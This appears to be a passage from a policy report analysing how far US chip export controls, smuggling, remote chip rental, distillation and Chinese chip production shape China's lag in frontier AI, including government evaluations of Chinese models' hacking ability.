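### Specialised biology models

Scientists train some models on genetic or protein sequences instead of text. These models can predict how a protein will behave or propose a new one, and they need far less compute than a frontier chatbot. The 2023 executive order therefore set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general figure. One hundred H200s could do that much work in about a month. Even the Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer in most countries import 1,700 of these chips in a year without a licence.

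The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers used one such model to generate a heavily modified virus, though the virus infects only bacteria. It also cites a survey that judged 23 per cent of the highest-performing biological tools to have high potential for misuse. More than three fifths of those were fully open source. Another survey found that only 3 per cent of 375 tools had any safeguards.

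Data may be scarcer than chips. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) argues that biological AI models depend heavily on biological data, which takes money and expertise to produce, and recommends restricting the small part most open to misuse. Some developers already leave such data out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the team behind Evo 2, a leading model of genetic sequences, excluded viruses known to infect humans. But the review warns that fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on new data, may restore abilities that developers tried to leave out. Fine-tuning takes much less compute than the original training, so a shortage of chips is unlikely to prevent it.

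Small biology models that anyone can download are not a complete substitute for a frontier model. Their designs often fail in the laboratory, and using them well has usually taken expertise. General-purpose AI agents can now operate some of them, which may make them useful to people with less training. Bengio and colleagues say there is little research on how much difference this makes. If the difference is large, restricting the compute behind general-purpose agents could still reduce the danger from the small models.

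### Compute at run time

A developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it work longer before it replies. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains from this on complex problems in mathematics, software and science. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first models trained to reason this way did as well on two hard tests as models with about ten times their training compute. At g = 6, a tenfold gain equals 1.3 years of ordinary progress.

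Someone who obtains a published model can improve its performance by spending more on each task, so a limit on training compute misses part of what makes a model capable. This approach suits hacking well, because a program can often check whether an attack has worked and try again. In the British tests on the Zero Energy network, a typical successful run cost less than $500. At that price, even a small criminal group that obtained a comparable model could afford to run it for a long time.

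But run-time compute also requires chips. One attack may need very few, while a state that wants thousands of agents working around the clock needs a data centre. Barnett argues more generally that if dangerous capabilities require a great deal of run-time compute, only large clusters will be able to reach them, and governments can watch large clusters. Controls on chips can therefore limit how many attacks a country runs at once, even if they cannot stop it from running any. Nobody appears to have published a systematic measurement of how hacking success rises with run-time compute, so it is unclear how tight that limit would be.

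### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Companies commonly use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. That reduction equals about two years of ordinary progress at g = 6. But DistilBERT was tiny by modern standards, and a student of a frontier model may not do nearly as well.

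American companies have repeatedly accused Chinese ones in 2026 of distilling their models without permission. On 12 February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that Chinese firms were using intermediaries to get round its access restrictions, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling its models, Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

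IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* cites anonymous sources who claim that both companies relied heavily on Astra's outputs to train their latest models. Nobody has published account records or training data that would confirm this, and Moonshot has previously denied building its models through distillation. The earlier accusations rest on the accusers' own logs, which are probably good evidence that somebody harvested a lot of answers. However, the logs cannot show how much those answers improved the resulting models.

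More independent evidence comes from Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. It found that distillation of American models had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use, with official encouragement, mostly to train smaller models. Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation is a standard technique and that they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Beijing has also threatened "countermeasures" if Washington tries to constrain Chinese models. Computer Weekly adds that the American companies also face accusations of training on other people's data without permission. The charge of hypocrisy may be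 fair, but it doesn't affect whether distillation weakens the chip controls.

Anthropic thinks the episode strengthens the case for controls. According to *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026), the company argues that Chinese progress depends partly on capabilities taken from American models, and that taking them at scale requires advanced chips. Rough arithmetic suggests that learning from the harvested answers is the part that takes little computing power. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens and that the student model used 30 billion parameters (weights) to process each token. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one pass through the data would need about 6 × 10^21 operations. One hundred H200s could do that in less than two days.

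Anthropic is right that a developer using distillation needs many more chips for the rest of the work. It has to build a capable student model first, and it may use the harvested answers in further rounds of trial and error that take much more computing power than a single pass. Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Distillation also doesn't normally let a student overtake its teacher. So it can shorten a follower's delay considerably, but the follower still depends on someone else having trained the stronger model.

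The American companies can make distillation harder without chip controls. Anthropic says new safeguards have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent, although the Chinese developers reportedly then turned to OpenAI. Martindale expects direct harvesting to be fairly simple to stop, but thinks it will be harder to stop developers from buying other people's conversations with a model.

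Distillation probably passes on some dangerous skills more readily than others. American developers filter requests about biological weapons, so someone distilling their models would get few useful answers on that subject but a great deal of programming, which is closely related to hacking. Anthropic also warns that a distilled model may lack the original's safeguards.

### Biology, chemistry and cyber compared

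In biology, general-purpose models depend moderately on restricted chips, and specialised models depend on them only weakly. The chatbots that answer virology questions better than experts came from very large training runs, and a developer with few chips could not have built them first. But that advantage shrinks quickly. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 16 each year, then by December 2026 training a model as helpful as those in the mid-2025 laboratory trial would take between about a fifth and a fiftieth of the original compute. Specialised design tools need so few chips that the controls hardly affect them, and access to data and laboratory skill matter more.

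Chemical capabilities seem to depend only weakly on training compute, though few people have studied this. Bengio and colleagues say that chemical risks have been tested less than biological ones. The 2022 toxic-molecule system was small, and lack of knowledge is probably not the main obstacle to a chemical attack. A frontier model may explain chemistry better than a weaker one, but there is no good evidence that the difference determines whether an attack succeeds.

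Hacking probably depends most on large-scale training. Only the newest and most expensive models have finished the hardest simulated attacks, and nothing in the evidence suggests that a small specialised model could do the same. This link is inferred from general capability, because nobody appears to have measured how hacking skill varies with training compute. The need for large-scale training may also delay attackers only briefly. If the National Cyber Security Centre's forecast is right, an open-weight model will match Astra's hacking skills within about sixteen months of Astra's release. Attackers could then use that model without training their own, though they would still need enough chips to run it.

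## How restricted buyers still obtain computing power

A developer with a hundredth of the leader's computing power needs roughly two years to catch up. Chinese developers may have far more than that, since they can smuggle restricted chips, rent chips in other countries, buy chips that Washington licenses for export, or use Chinese chips. How much the controls achieve depends on how much computing power these routes supply, and the public figures on this are poor.

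### Smuggling

In a typical scheme, a company in a country where the sale is legal orders servers, falsely tells the supplier they are for its own use and sends them on to somebody else. Singapore prosecutes the false claim as fraud but does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). A reseller that told its supplier the truth might therefore break American law without committing an offence in Singapore.

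In February 2025 Singapore charged three people with fraud over server purchases, and in April 2026 it charged a fourth. All four faced additional charges by July, when prosecutors also charged four companies. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), authorities had seized or frozen more than $56 million of assets by then. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports a further charge in November over 917 servers that may contain Nvidia processors. If each server held eight H200s, the 917 would contain about 7,300 chips.

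The American cases are larger. The Commerce and Justice Departments say they have charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*.

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips, but the American charges allow a rough estimate of how many investigators detected. If "billions" means $2 billion, and a chip with its share of the server costs between $25,000 and $60,000, the defendants would have dealt in 33,000 to 80,000 chips. A figure in the middle, 50,000 H200s, is about what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country outside the allied group over three years. The number that reached China could be lower, since these are allegations and officials may have stopped some of the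 shipments. It could also be several times higher, because the charges don't cover smuggling that went undetected.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a data-centre company in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia processors. American authorities suspect it of helping to divert restricted chips to China, but they have disclosed no charges against it, and no court has found that it did so.

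The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American officials inspected the company with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang, a senior executive. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a New York Times report that Commerce handed over the case after Nvidia's lawyers contacted Commerce agents. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure.

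Singapore had opened its own investigation into possible false declarations in February 2025. The companies under investigation had bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). A year later, police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Huang had committed an offence relating to those declarations. They gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information about her role, and Singapore barred her from returning. The prime minister confirmed that the investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026). Malaysia is also checking whether hardware imported by a Megaspeed subsidiary has since left the country.

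On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* quotes the reason, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion. BIS can meet that standard without proving that any chips reached China. One of the seven, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, had helped finance a Megaspeed affiliate. Alibaba denies that the subsidiary diverted restricted chips and plans to challenge the listing, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*.

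US officials reportedly also suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence. China rejects the claim, and Singapore did not investigate her for espionage. The case became famous because of a personal scandal connecting her with Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November and returned 11 days later. None of this helps establish how many chips Megaspeed diverted, if any.

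Nvidia cut Megaspeed off about a month after investigators asked for its records, but the government took another 17 months to restrict the company. In that time, a smuggler could have moved a great deal of hardware through suppliers that were slower than Nvidia to cut it off.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could rent them. For example, a data-centre owner in Malaysia would lawfully import the chips, and the Chinese customer would send its programs and data there over the internet. The 2023 rule barred exports "for an entity" based in China but did not expressly mention computing services. The National Law Review (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to rank regularly among the top ten importers of the most advanced American AI chips while demand in China fell.

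No good public total exists for rented computing power, but individual projects can be large. The Hindustan Times, citing the New York Times, reports that a Malaysian data centre called A201 is due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers and is expected to serve a Chinese technology company. At the prices assumed for the smuggling estimate, $500 million would buy about 8,000 to 20,000 chips.

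Rented chips are less useful than smuggled ones to anyone who needs secrecy, because the data centre's owner can see who the customer is and can switch the service off. This hardly matters to a company training a commercial model, but an intelligence service would presumably not use rented chips for its most sensitive work.

### The remote-access rule

The new rule, section 744.24 of the export regulations, took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre if the sender knows that the centre gives companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau, or with an ultimate parent there, access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. The National Law Review calculates that 758 H200s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s would exceed the limit. BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban.

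"Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability. BIS expects the seller to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company.

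Separate buildings count together if they are "linked data centres", meaning a network lets them share work as a single facility. This stops an owner from dividing one big cluster into several small ones on paper. A Chinese company could still rent just under the limit from each of ten unconnected owners. It would have trouble training one large model that way, because connecting the sites would probably make them count as linked, but it could run ten sets of experiments or many copies of a finished model.

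The rule also applies after delivery. If a data centre buys its chips for local customers and later gives Chinese customers more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance), BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that the licence requirement applies even if the owner took no part in the original export.

Data centres that already provided significant computing power to D:5 companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The stated penalty affects future chip purchases, so a data centre that already owns all the chips it needs has less reason to comply than one planning to expand.

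Companies may keep renting computing power without a licence for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products, services or content, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must do nothing else, and it cannot generate new content. This exception lets a Chinese shopping site keep recommending products, for example. But the same chips can also train a language model, so BIS must either trust the reports or find a way to check them.

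The rule does not cover computing power rented inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country, although American investigators can reach those data centres more easily than ones in Malaysia.

BIS also now requires a licence to ship these chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their intended use. It considers diversion likely in these countries, so this part of the rule targets smuggling more than renting. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor must apply for one. When deciding on applications, BIS considers the country's own export controls and its help with enforcement, according to a separate summary in the National Law Review (2026).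 The government may add more countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Holland & Knight also lists a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

At 16 bits, the threshold equals 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17. Running at a realistic 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, which is 7.776 million seconds, the largest cluster below the limit would perform

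7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. That is more than 200 times as much, and the cluster would need about 53 years to do it. The threshold is low enough to act as a barrier to repeating the largest training runs.

The limit looks less strict for an efficient model. The same cluster would need about five months to perform the estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, or roughly half that time if it trained at 8-bit precision. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 to 16 a year, 2.3 × 10^24 operations will be enough to match Grok 4 about two to three years after its release.

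The limit does much less to prevent attacks with existing models than to slow the development of dangerous new ones. The cluster would consist of about 95 eight-chip servers. If one server can run one copy of a strong open-weight model, a group of hackers could run dozens of copies at once without the data centre needing a licence.

Lawyers and exporters are more likely to complain that the threshold is too low. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls it notably low and compares it with the Diffusion Rule, which would have let a buyer import more than twice as much without a licence. The comparison is imperfect because the old figure covered one buyer's purchases in a year, while the new one covers the access a data centre gives to restricted companies. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold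 to be one of the main subjects.

### The dispute over legal authority

The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS control the export, re-export and transfer of goods, software and technology. A customer who rents a chip remotely receives none of these. For that reason, BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests it thought it needed Congress's help. The bill has some support in both parties but has not become law. WilmerHale therefore thinks it unclear whether BIS has authority for everything in the new rule.

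BIS can argue that it is still controlling hardware, because it has long based licence requirements on what a buyer intends to do with a product, and renting chips to a Chinese company is one such use. That argument seems good for new shipments, but it is harder to apply when a data centre that has had its chips for a year signs a new customer, since nothing physical moves. WilmerHale also notes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition the licences for those data centres would lift.

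BIS now says the words "for an entity" in the 2023 rule always covered a data centre's chips if a restricted company bought them directly or indirectly, or used more than half of the computing power remotely. It advises companies that violated the requirement to report themselves. The National Law Review ridicules this because many companies in the region believed they were operating legally. The law firm Morrison Foerster, writing to its clients, calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable".

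Government agencies also appear to have disagreed about the rule. WilmerHale sees a sign of this in BIS's announcement, which described the rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule can still have an effect while its legality is disputed, because most foreign data centres will want more American chips and few will want to risk their supply to find out whether BIS would lose in court.

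### Licensed sales

Chinese companies can also ask to buy some chips. Under the rule of 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth (the speed at which data moves between processor and memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below the TPP limit, while the MI325X, made by Nvidia's American rival AMD, is just below it at 20,919.

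The exporter has to certify several things:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders, and the sale will not take factory capacity away from chips meant for them.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of the number shipped for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory will test the chips before they leave, although it may test a sample from each batch.
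- The buyer will screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.
- The sale does not breach the existing controls on military and other prohibited users.

The applicant also has to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first. President Trump tied approval of H200 sales to a 25 per cent fee, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Applications to send the same chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country still face a presumption of denial.

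None of these conditions concerns the models a buyer will train. A Chinese laboratory could meet them all, build a model that is very good at hacking and publish its weights. The conditions may still keep some chips from the armed forces, but Lau and colleagues describe a New York Times investigation that found that the buyers and server assemblers approved early on included companies with ties to blacklisted firms or military suppliers.

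By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Tencent was allowed 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, and the Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. If all the approved chips were H200s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they would need about 17 days to perform as many operations as Grok 4's training used. They would also make up more than 1,100 clusters of the smallest size for which the November rule requires a licence. The same fear of Chinese training runs seems unlikely to have produced both the approvals and the rule.

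But none of the approved chips had shipped as of May, and Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s to China. The number delivered in between does not seem to be public. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. So far, licensing has mattered more for the restricted chips it could supply than for those it is known to have supplied. That could change quickly, because sales under valid licences would need only a willing seller and a willing buyer.

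### Chinese production

American rules are least able to restrict chips that Chinese companies design and make themselves. Huawei, the largest of these suppliers, shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). The article, by a former congressman who opposes new controls, gives no source. A high figure would also support his argument that the controls have helped Chinese competitors, so it needs confirmation. Reliable 2026 figures for other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, are scarce.

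Chips also differ in speed, so a count alone is a poor measure of computing power. If Huawei's average processor does between a third and four fifths as much work as an H200, the half-year's shipments would equal about 190,000 to 460,000 H200s, several times the quantity in the American smuggling charges. Even if the Townhall figure is twice the true one, Chinese production probably supplies more new computing power than the smuggling that investigators have found.

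Two limits keep China's chip industry from supplying much more computing power. The first is access to the extreme ultraviolet machines that the most advanced factories use to print circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet machines and expose the same layer several times to get similar detail, which takes longer and makes defects more likely. The second limit is high-bandwidth memory. South Korean and American companies make nearly all of it, and a December 2024 US rule restricted its sale to China. A processor without enough fast memory often sits idle until data arrives, so a Chinese chip may do less work than its rated speed implies.

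It is unclear how tight either limit was in 2026. Huawei may have relied partly on stockpiled components. If so, its factories and suppliers might not be able to sustain the pace. But Chinese memory makers are developing their own high-bandwidth memory, and any success would relieve the shortage.

Chinese designers have also had chips made in other countries. Foreign factories must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre processors unless they can show otherwise. For designers that are Chinese or have a Chinese parent company, the November rule removed two of the ways to rebut that presumption, so these designers will generally need American approval. This should make it harder to hide an AI processor among orders for ordinary chips, but it does not affect factories in China that operate outside American control.

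### The bills in Congress

Congress may soon make some of these controls law. The sponsors of three bills spent November urging colleagues to include them in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Eastland reports that by 4 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed, and leaders expected to release the full text within days. Both chambers still have to pass the Act.

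The AI Overwatch Act began as a bill to require licences for advanced chips going to China and other countries of concern and to give Congress notice before approvals, much as it gets before major arms sales. Accounts of the newer version differ. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on selling chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Lau and colleagues, writing a few days earlier, describe a permanent ban on the most advanced chips and on remote access to them. If Eastland is right, the ban would not cover the older H200, and the administration could go on licensing it.

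The act also covers Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres, through provisions the White House added, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Depending on their wording, these provisions could settle much of the dispute about BIS's authority without the separate Remote Access Security Act. They would do less to settle whether some of this renting was already illegal in 2023, as BIS claims.

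The MATCH Act is aimed at Chinese chip production. The version introduced in April would have restricted sales of deep ultraviolet machines and advanced etching tools, and supporters named Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and the memory maker ChangXin among the companies it should stop. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that it gave allied governments 150 days to adopt similar restrictions before the United States applied its own rules to their companies. An earlier draft would have banned ASML and other toolmakers from servicing restricted machines already in China, but lawmakers have since softened the bill to allow this with American permission. The machines need regular maintenance, so the effect on Chinese output may depend on how often the United States grants permission.

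The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so all three bills seem to have a good chance of passing. Until Congress passes the next defence bill, the administration can change both the H200 policy and the remote-access rule without a vote.

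## How much delay the controls have produced

In 2026 the best Chinese models have been roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones. Researchers can measure that lag fairly well, but determining how much of it the controls caused is much harder, because nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have done with unlimited access to chips.

### Lag and delay

The delay the controls have caused is a difference between two lags:

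delay = observed lag − lag without the controls

Researchers can measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, but not how much of that lag the controls caused. Suppose a Chinese model reaches some level of capability eight months after an American one. If Chinese developers would have been six months behind without the controls, the controls account for two months of the lag. If they would have been level, the controls account for all eight.

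The usual solution to this problem, comparing the periods before and after a policy began, is hard to apply here because almost every model in the comparisons is newer than the first controls. Those controls date from October 2022, five months before OpenAI released GPT-4.

The subtraction also assumes that the controls did not speed up American AI development, for example by leaving more chips for American companies. Faster American development would lengthen the lag without delaying any Chinese model.

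The observed lag is a rough ceiling on how long the controls have delayed Chinese models. This assumes that Chinese developers would not have taken the lead without the controls, and that the controls did not affect the pace of American developers.

### Measurements of general capability

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average three months, or about 7 points, behind the best models overall. For the period since January 2026, it puts the gap at four months and 8 points.

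These figures are a reasonable proxy for China's lag, because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese and Chinese companies do not seem to sell anything much better. In spring 2026 Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, available only as a service, scored 149.1. Models that companies use only internally could be stronger.

The lag in months and the gap in points don't quite match. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. The mismatch may be partly because a lag in months measures how long a follower took to match an old score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from another index. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a score that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then Claude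 Fable 5 was 9 points higher, and nobody knew how long Z.ai would need to match that.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found a longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it about eight months behind. CAISI borrows its method from the scoring of examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

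p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the values that best fit the results. V4 Pro's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, had more than ten times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

DeepSeek's own choice of tests suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI's figure is probably nearer the truth, because CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance and kept some of them private, so DeepSeek could not tune its model to those. *How far behind are open models* also finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It warns that private testers may exaggerate the gap if they rely on hosting companies that run open models badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro itself.

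CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI has a political agenda and points out that its chart shows the gap widening, while an index from the company Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant. But CAISI does not always report larger gaps. In July, its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

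Other estimates are less precise. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the lag at up to nine months and names export controls as one cause. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a performance gap of around 3 per cent, the smallest on record. A small percentage gap can still correspond to a long delay, since 8 points on Epoch AI's index is only about 5 per cent of GPT-5.5's score.

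### Measurements of hacking ability

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models from most of 2025.

On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. The lag was longer on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best model even at release. V4-Pro's lag on the network was therefore longer than the published range suggests, though UK AISI gives the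 networks less weight because it has only a few. UK AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not adjust its test set-up to suit them.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar, more recent finding from October 2026 that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. Epoch AI and UK AISI use different tests, so the two estimates do not show that the lag has grown.

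### The assessment of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American institutes published a joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which compares K3 with the most capable American models on ExploitBench (the set of 41 browser flaws) and The Last Ones. The table also includes an average ExploitBench score for American models from ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of press coverage.

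| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32 per cent | About 76 per cent on average |
| Flaws through which the model ran code of its choosing | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress on The Last Ones | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Attempts that finished The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

ExploitBench gives credit for intermediate stages, so K3 scored 32 per cent without ever reaching the most serious result. It still did better than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, which scored 24 per cent and reached step 11 on average.

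UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help, once someone gives it access and tells it to attack. Before K3, only four publicly released closed models had finished the test network. As in the earlier British tests, nobody was defending the network, and its designers had built in a route through it.

The institutes called the assessment preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, they ran only a selection of their tests, and their overall estimate of its hacking ability relies on ExploitBench alone. The single completed attack is also weak evidence of how often K3 would succeed, because one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The average number of steps is more informative because it uses all ten attempts.

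The institutes switched off system-level safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so the public gets less help from those models than the table suggests. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For an ordinary criminal, the practical difference between K3 and an American model may therefore be smaller than the difference in scores, and K3 may even be more useful.

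The assessment doesn't give K3's lag in months, but earlier results on The Last Ones allow a rough estimate. K3 got further than GLM-5.2, which had matched a model from November 2025, but not as far as Claude Mythos Preview, which averaged 22 steps in April 2026. That puts K3 between three and eight months behind, close to UK AISI's range for the other two Chinese models.

### Biology and chemistry

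Nobody appears to have published an equivalent measurement for biological or chemical weapons. UK AISI warns readers not to draw conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but it recorded only how often the model answered and in how much detail, and did not check whether the answers were right. GLM-5.2 answered more often than American models and less often than other Chinese ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* also measures refusals, across 52 models. Refusals offer little protection in an open-weight model, because anyone running it can remove them.

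The available capability results are old, or only loosely related to weapons:

- Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a Chinese translation of an American think tank's report, gives DeepSeek-R1 a score of 38.6 per cent on a virology test, well above the human average. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and a single score from that time says little about the lag now.
- In April 2026 SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with leading closed and open-weight models on its private biology tests. GPT-5.5 came first or among the first few on the knowledge tests, but that ranking does not translate into a lag in months.
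- *BioStudyBench* (2026) tests the analysis of ordinary biomedical studies. GLM 5.3 passed 81 per cent of tasks, compared with about 95 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 75 per cent for another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna. The test has only 25 tasks and concerns harmless research.

The only evidence for chemistry comes from general science examinations. On one that covers graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 91 per cent. The examination is too easy to separate leading models, so the equal scores are not evidence that the lag is short on harder work.

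Officials who cite engineered diseases to justify the controls therefore have to assume that China's AI lag in biology is similar to its overall lag. It could be longer, because Chinese developers who train their models on the outputs of American ones get few answers about dangerous biology, or shorter, because much of the relevant knowledge is in published papers.

### Evidence that the controls bind

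If the controls work, Chinese developers should be training models with much less computing power than their American rivals. National figures don't show whether this is the case. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI, but they do not give each country's share, so the two could be nearly equal or the United States could have several times as much.

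Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained with 4.2 × 10^24 operations and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24. It estimates 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5 and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, though it calls these two figures speculative. By these estimates, the Chinese models used between about a tenth and a hundredth as much training compute as the American ones.

Chinese developers have also complained of shortages. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024, more than two years ago, that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He had an interest in getting the ban lifted, but he was also admitting a weakness that companies normally prefer to hide.

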